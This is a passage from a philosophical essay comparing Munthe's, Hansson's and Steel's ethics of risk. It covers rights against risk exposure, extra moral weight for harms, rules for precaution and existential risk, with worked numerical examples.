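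Munthe doubts that he can. Later generations might care about different harms than the first planners did. They might also continue a plan even though the planners had discounted their interests, perhaps because they want to treat their own descendants more decently. And some harms may fall on people who live after the plan has ended, for example if buried waste leaks long afterward. Steel could answer that each generation would extend the plan a little further. That helps with the leak only if some generation along the way cares about the people it will affect.

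This seems to me the clearest case for Munthe's side. Past delays were bad by almost anyone's standards, but people disagree about how much a death in three hundred years should count now, and later generations' willingness to cooperate does not settle that question.

### Hansson's right against risk

Hansson agrees with Munthe that standard ethical theories handle risk badly. Unlike Munthe, he starts from each person's right not to be exposed to risk by others, in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). Munthe has commented on Hansson's theory, but Hansson doesn't seem to have discussed Munthe's book in print.

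A right against all risk would have the same defect as Jonas's ban on risking human extinction. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, which draws on several of Hansson's papers, points out that nobody could even drive a car under such a right. The right could apply only above a certain probability of harm, but nobody has found a credible way to choose that threshold, and it seems wrong to set it without considering the activity's benefits. The right also cannot depend on everyone's actual consent, because a few people could then block any factory whose emissions might disturb them.

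The entry describes two simple ways of weighing risks, and Hansson finds both inadequate. The collectivist principle permits putting a person at risk whenever the benefits to anyone are large enough. Most risk analysts reason this way, but taken to extremes, this reasoning neglects individual rights. The individualist principle requires that the benefits go to the person who bears the risk, which lets small minorities prevent social progress.

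Hansson's conditions for overriding the right fall between these two. Others may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A passing car puts a pedestrian at risk without benefiting her, but she benefits from living in a society with ambulances, deliveries and buses, and she may drive too. Requiring the system to benefit her as well as others demands more than the collectivist principle does.

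### Many small contributions

Munthe argues that precaution fits poorly into a framework of individual rights. Many environmental risks come from countless small contributions, none of which makes a noticeable difference alone. Preventing them may impose a loss on someone without sparing any particular person a comparable loss. He therefore treats precaution in public policy as a public good, a benefit that people share whether or not they helped to produce it. His own book, which predates Hansson's 2013 book, already had sections on rights and on precaution as a collective good.

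If a city bans old diesel cars to clean up its air, a driver may lose a car she needs for work, even though her exhaust alone was too small a part of the pollution to measurably affect anyone's health. If the city had to justify her loss by identifying another person whose right her car was violating, it could not do so for her or for any other driver.

Hansson's conditions seem able to handle this case because they apply to the whole system, not to each car. City residents have a right not to be endangered by traffic as a whole unless the system is fair and benefits them. The driver breathes the same air and gains from everyone else's restraint. If she loses more than she gains, perhaps because she lives outside the city, the city could compensate her. Hansson and Martin Peterson have written about the obligations that remain after someone exposes the public to a risk, so such compensation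 would be consistent with the theory.

Climate policy is a harder case because many of the people who bear its burdens will die before most of the benefits arrive. Hansson could reply that future people have a right not to be endangered by us, and that we can't complain about losing a freedom we never had. This reply works well enough when people lose only money or convenience, but less well when the precaution itself puts people at risk. For example, if a government replaces coal with nuclear power mainly to protect people in the next century, those who live beside the new reactor bear an extra risk. The system may not work to their advantage, even if it is much better for humanity as a whole.

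Under Hansson's conditions, as I understand them, the neighbours would have a serious complaint unless the government made the arrangement good for them too. Munthe would count the risk to them as a reason against the reactor, but he would let a large enough benefit to others outweigh it. This makes his theory more flexible but also brings it closer to the collectivist principle, which risks sacrificing a few people whenever enough others gain.

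Two philosophers who both want an ethics of risk can thus disagree about whether the reactor may go ahead, which gives some support to Steel's worry about baggage. But Steel would face the same question in different terms. He would have to decide whether the risk to the neighbours meets his harm condition, and the history of late responses to other hazards doesn't settle whether they should bear that risk for the sake of people not yet born.

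## Can the theory say how much precaution is enough?

Munthe argues that whether people living near a new reactor must accept the extra risk depends on how much weight that risk has relative to the benefit to everyone else. He offers a scale for such questions and a rule for placing decisions on it, but he gives no numbers for either.

### Risk neutrality as a minimum

Munthe gets the midpoint of his scale, risk neutrality, from the modest premise that, other things being equal, a harm matters at least as much as a benefit of the same size. He extends this to expected values, holding that creating a risk is at least as irresponsible as preventing a chance of benefit with the same expected value.

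An official who accepts an expected loss of five lives to save an expected four therefore falls short of risk neutrality and has decided irresponsibly. If the expected saving is six, she meets the minimum, but that may not be enough.

Munthe cites Hansson's 1999 suggestion that calls for more precaution may only be complaints about decision-makers who fall short of risk neutrality. Officials who are optimistic about technology may count its benefits in full but its risks only in part. In that case, people who ask for precaution are asking for ordinary risk analysis without the bias.

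In his Swiss report, Munthe says that even risk neutrality may well require much more costly precautions than governments usually accept in many areas of technology policy. He relies on Hansson for the claim that governments are optimistic about risk, although Steel's record of costly delays would also support it. If the claim is right, the exact weight given to harms matters less in practice than in theory, because Munthe and a careful economist would give regulators the same advice until policy became risk neutral.

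### The argument from two bets

Munthe thinks responsible decision-makers should sometimes be more cautious than risk neutrality requires, because harms can matter more morally than benefits of the same size. He calls this extra importance the weight of evil.

Munthe's main argument compares two bets. In one, you have an even chance of winning or losing €1, and in the other, €10,000. Both have an expected value of zero, so a risk-neutral person should be indifferent between them, but most people are not. In the 2020 encyclopedia entry, he raises the stakes to doubling or losing everything you own.

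Economists have a simpler explanation. An extra euro is worth less to people the more money they have. Suppose a woman owns €20,000 and the value of her wealth to her is its square root. If she doesn't bet, that value is about 141. The large bet leaves her with either €30,000, worth about 173, or €10,000, worth 100, for an average of about 137. She should refuse the bet even if harms have no extra moral weight, because losing would lower that value more than winning would raise it. For the €1 bet, the difference is too small to notice.

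The philosopher Tanja Rechnitzer reports in *Applying Reflective Equilibrium* (2022) that several writers, including Sunstein, reason this way about precaution in general. They think expected utility theory already accounts for aversion to large losses, so no separate principle is needed when the probabilities are known. Rechnitzer does not direct the point at Munthe, but it applies to his example. The weight of evil concerns harms and benefits of equal size, so a bet whose loss is really larger than its gain can't be used to test it.

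Munthe also gives a version without money. In one gamble, you either keep or break a minor promise to a friend. In the other, you either murder a friend or don't. He says it is clearly worth risking a minor lie to avoid risking a murder. That is true, but a risk-neutral person would agree, because the two gambles don't have equal expected values. Murder is far worse than a broken promise, and not murdering someone isn't a benefit that makes up for the chance of doing it.

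A better test would use a gain and a loss that matter equally to the person affected. Suppose a water company could add a substance to a customer's water that was as likely to make her next ten years somewhat better as to make them worse by the same amount. Most people would probably say the company would be wrong to add it. The diminishing value of money can't explain that reaction, but they might object because nobody asked her.

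Munthe also appeals to the common view that harming someone is worse than failing to give them an equal benefit. Simon Knutsson, who has written with Munthe, makes a similar appeal in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025). He cites Munthe's theory as one that gives extra weight to harms, and argues that a driver may expose pedestrians to slightly more risk to get an injured person to hospital and spare them chronic pain, but not merely to make someone's pleasure more intense. This supports giving more weight to suffering than to what Knutsson calls a pure benefit, one that doesn't reduce anything bad.

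Few benefits in environmental policy are pure, however. The imaginary crop's main benefit is that it would end the damage done by pesticides and fertilisers. If that damage counts as a harm, it should get extra weight too, and the two weights might cancel out. Munthe evidently doesn't think they do, since he says that giving evil more weight means tolerating more of the damage from present farming. This makes sense if the possible ecological disaster is a much larger harm and the extra weight increases with the size of the harm.

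### Simple and relative progressiveness

Under Munthe's first rule for setting the weight, simple progressiveness, the weight increases with the size of the possible harm, so people should be willing to give up more to avoid the risk of a larger harm. He prefers another rule, relative progressiveness, under which the weight depends on the other options. If one of them is already "good enough", the risks of more dangerous options become much harder to justify.

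Munthe gives no exact weights and says that how much more serious the risks become "can be varied". The numbers in this example are therefore not his. Option A brings a certain benefit of 12 and a 10 per cent risk of a harm of 100. The expected harm is 10, so A is worth +2. If the harm is weighted by 1.5, the expected harm rises to 15 and A is worth −3. The alternative to A involves no great harm, so it gets no extra weight.

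| Rule | Value of A | Choice if the alternative is acceptable and worth +1 | Choice if the alternative is unacceptable and worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutrality | +2 | A | A |
| Simple progressiveness | −3 | The alternative | The alternative |
| Relative progressiveness | −3 beside an acceptable alternative, otherwise +2 | The alternative | A |

Both weighted rules reject A when the alternative is acceptable. When the alternative is unacceptable, simple progressiveness still rejects A, but relative progressiveness drops the extra weight and permits A.

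The rules disagree only when the alternative is worth between −3 and +2. If it is worth more than +2, even a risk-neutral person rejects A, and if it is worth less than −3, even simple progressiveness favours A. A larger weight would widen this range, so a regulator who doesn't know the weight can't tell how often her choice of rule will matter.

Munthe's medical example shows why he prefers the relative rule. A new drug may have side effects worse than the disease. Doctors should accept much uncertainty about the drug if the disease is serious and no treatment exists, but wait for more evidence if a decent treatment exists. Under simple progressiveness, the side effects would have the same weight in both cases, and patients with no other treatment might have to go without the drug.

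Munthe applies the same reasoning to countries. People in dire circumstances may take technological risks that would be irresponsible in most of Europe, where life is already fairly good. But if a richer country could provide and pay for a safer solution, more precaution is appropriate, and the richer country has a duty to pay for it.

The good-enough option doesn't always win. If the sure benefit of A were 20 instead of 12, A would be worth +5 even with the extra weight, so it would beat an acceptable alternative worth +1. In his slides Munthe calls the idea "indirectly sufficientarianist", after the view that what matters most is that people have enough.

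But the rule is awkwardly sensitive to small changes in the alternative. Suppose an alternative is acceptable when it is worth at least zero. If it improves from just below zero to just above it, A falls from +2 to −3, although nothing about A has changed. Munthe could avoid the jump by increasing the weight gradually, but he describes the increase as drastic. Either way, a regulator can't use the rule until she knows what makes an alternative acceptable.

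### Paying for better evidence

The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the risk is 10 per cent. Regulators usually have much poorer information, and have to choose between deciding now and investigating further. Munthe calls a lack of relevant information a knowledge gap. He holds that there is always an ethical reason to narrow such gaps before deciding, though other reasons can outweigh it. Postponing the decision is then another option for the regulator to compare with the rest.

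Steel discusses the same problem under the name "epistemic precaution", which covers how much we need to know before a decision is justified. According to Munthe, Steel's reasons for seeking better evidence are instrumental and historical, in that it serves to produce better results. Munthe also considers seeking it a basic part of acting responsibly, because he counts the failure to improve poor information as negligence.

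Economists judge whether a study is worth doing by estimating how much it would improve the decision and comparing that with what it costs. In the 2019 article, Munthe objects that this method can show that some gaps in knowledge don't matter, because closing them wouldn't change the decision, but that it leaves most cases unresolved.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a study costs 5 and is expected to improve the decision by 4. An economist would skip it. A regulator who follows Munthe has a further reason to do it, and if that reason is worth 2, she should go ahead. Munthe doesn't say how much that reason is worth, so she knows only that she should be somewhat more willing to pay for research than the economist.

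With its weight of evil and basic reason to seek evidence, Munthe's theory can lead to different decisions from cost-benefit analysis. In the standard form of that analysis, as Rechnitzer describes it, analysts price each outcome by what people would pay for it or accept as compensation, then recommend the option with the highest expected value. Munthe's regulator would reject some options that this method recommends, such as A when the alternative is worth +1.

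But an economist could multiply large harms by 1.5, add a bonus for better evidence and leave the rest of standard risk analysis unchanged. Munthe himself says that a sound principle for knowledge gaps could be fitted into it. Economists also already give extra value to options that keep other choices open when knowledge is likely to improve and one choice, such as clearing a rainforest, is irreversible. This extra value, called quasi-option value, is a reason to wait.

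Relative progressiveness would be a bigger change, because the weight of a harm would depend on the other available options. Munthe's theory is therefore distinct from cost-benefit analysis, but how much its advice differs depends on the weights it assigns.

### Existential risks and Pascal's wager

Munthe himself makes the most direct criticism of the theory on this point. In the 2019 article, he calls his 2011 theory "too unspecific" to handle existential risks and says it depends too much on practical fixes by institutions. He makes similar criticisms of Hansson's and Gardiner's approaches.

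Munthe defines an existential risk as a knowledge gap that includes the possibility of an "ultimate harm", such as the end of humanity or of nearly everything valuable. With ordinary risks, institutions can stop searching for evidence at a somewhat arbitrary point. Drug regulators, for example, list the kinds of evidence they require and then decide. This is good enough because reaching a decision eventually matters more than being surer. When the possible harm is an ultimate one, it is hard to say that anything matters more than being sure. Each such risk could then take up all the money and time people have, a problem Munthe calls the "black hole challenge".

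The article grew partly out of two 2015 blog posts in which Munthe compared the case for attending to existential risks with Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, however unlikely it is, because the possible reward is eternal. Munthe asked people who worry about existential risks to explain either why they don't also go to mass or where they would stop applying such reasoning. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gave three replies in a 2016 book, and Munthe reports and rejects all three.

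One reply to Pascal was that religions make incompatible demands, so his argument doesn't favour any particular action. Munthe responds that there are just as many ways to imagine the end of humanity. But a jealous god may punish people for worshipping another, whereas a telescope that looks for asteroids doesn't make a pandemic worse, except by using up money. Telescopes wouldn't have to use up all the money either, because each new one would probably find fewer undiscovered asteroids than the last, so someone who maximises expected value would eventually spend the next euro on something else.

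This answer works only if the harm is finite and not too large. Munthe writes of "(almost) infinitely powerful reasons", and people who count every possible future generation may have reasons nearly that strong.

Häggström also replied that the probabilities behind religious claims are much less well supported than those behind existential risks. Munthe objects that any cut-off for evidence is arbitrary, and that it is odd to dismiss a huge danger for being uncertain when the case for attending to such dangers rests entirely on their size. Finally, Häggström replied that he and others ask only for a moderate effort. Munthe doubts this, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom has called for making existential risk a global priority. He adds that anyone who wants a moderate effort has to justify the moderation. That demand is fair, but Munthe also has to justify the degree of precaution he asks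 for.

### Two proposals for where to stop

Simple progressiveness makes the problem worse, because it gives the largest harms the most extra weight. Relative progressiveness might help. Munthe imagines ten options for a risky new technology, numbered O0 to O9. O0 is to use it at once, O9 is never to use it, and O1 to O8 involve increasing amounts of research before a decision. If O5 is good enough, society would take too little account of what nobody yet knows by choosing any of O1 to O4. With O6 to O9, it would give up more than the extra caution is worth, and the excess would grow with each option. Society should do the research in O5 and then decide, knowing that it could have learned more.

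Munthe concedes that he has not worked out what makes an option good enough. The standard could be a compromise between the extremes in each situation, but he gives two counterexamples. If people already live 300 years and a technology might extend this to 400 or 500, every option is more than good enough, and almost no extra risk is worth taking. If people live only 30 years and the technology might extend this to 40 or 50, no option is good enough. Existential risks are also a problem for this standard, because they make one side of the comparison so large that there is no sensible middle.

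He therefore prefers a standard that doesn't vary with the situation. With such a standard, a government could refuse to give up clean drinking water or the fight against antibiotic resistance to fund an escape to other stars. But Munthe doesn't say what the standard is, and allows that nobody may be able to find one. An option that ignored extinction could hardly count as good enough, so the standard would have to include how large a chance of extinction is acceptable, which is much of what it was supposed to settle.

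His other, practical proposal is that governments set end points and exit points in advance. People are reluctant to start a huge project with no clear end, and once they have started one they tend to find reasons to continue. Without limits, Munthe argues, they will ignore existential risks altogether and spend too much on lesser ones. He finds this proposal slightly more promising than the fixed standard, because a practical limit can be somewhat arbitrary as long as it does its job "reasonably well".

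Munthe cites no psychological studies for these tendencies, and trusts readers to recognise them. Even if he is right about them, they show only that a limit is useful, not where it should be. If the limit is meant to get people to act at all, the best one might be the largest sacrifice they will tolerate, which could be far from moderate. A government that wanted a lower limit would need a reason that the practical argument doesn't supply.

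### A policy instead of a principle

Perhaps it is wrong to expect an exact answer. A 2014 review in *Ethics, Policy and Environment* describes Munthe's book as an attempt to identify the normative basis of the requirement of precaution. Rechnitzer emphasises Munthe's conclusion that "we do not need a precautionary principle" but a policy with a proper degree of precaution, and that theory should guide decision-makers who also use their own judgement. She takes him to mean that a complete ethics of risk would eventually replace the principle.

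On this reading, Munthe never promised the missing weights, because he did not set out to provide a formula. There is also a good reason to assess whole policies. Munthe, citing Hansson, points out that national rules may each look sensible but add up to far too much or too little precaution worldwide. The same could happen if ten regulators each chose their own O5.

Rechnitzer summarises Steel's procedure in two steps. An official first chooses a safety target and defines harm as missing it. She then chooses the least demanding standard of evidence that lets the resulting principle be applied consistently. She can follow these steps, but she has to choose the target herself. Munthe tells her more than Steel does about what should influence that choice, including whether she already has an acceptable alternative and how good her evidence is. Two conscientious officials could still take all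 of this into account and choose very different targets.

Knutsson reaches a fairly definite conclusion without assigning any weights. He argues that measures to prevent human extinction should generally also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a vast scale, or at least not increase it. Preventing wars might qualify. His conclusion restricts which measures people may take, whereas Munthe's end points restrict how much they spend. But Knutsson also draws on other ideas about consent and suffering, and he doubts that anything has positive value. Someone who accepts only Munthe's extra weight for harms might still support a measure that greatly reduced the chance of extinction and slightly increased the risk of vast suffering. To decide whether to support it, she would need to know how large the extra weight is.
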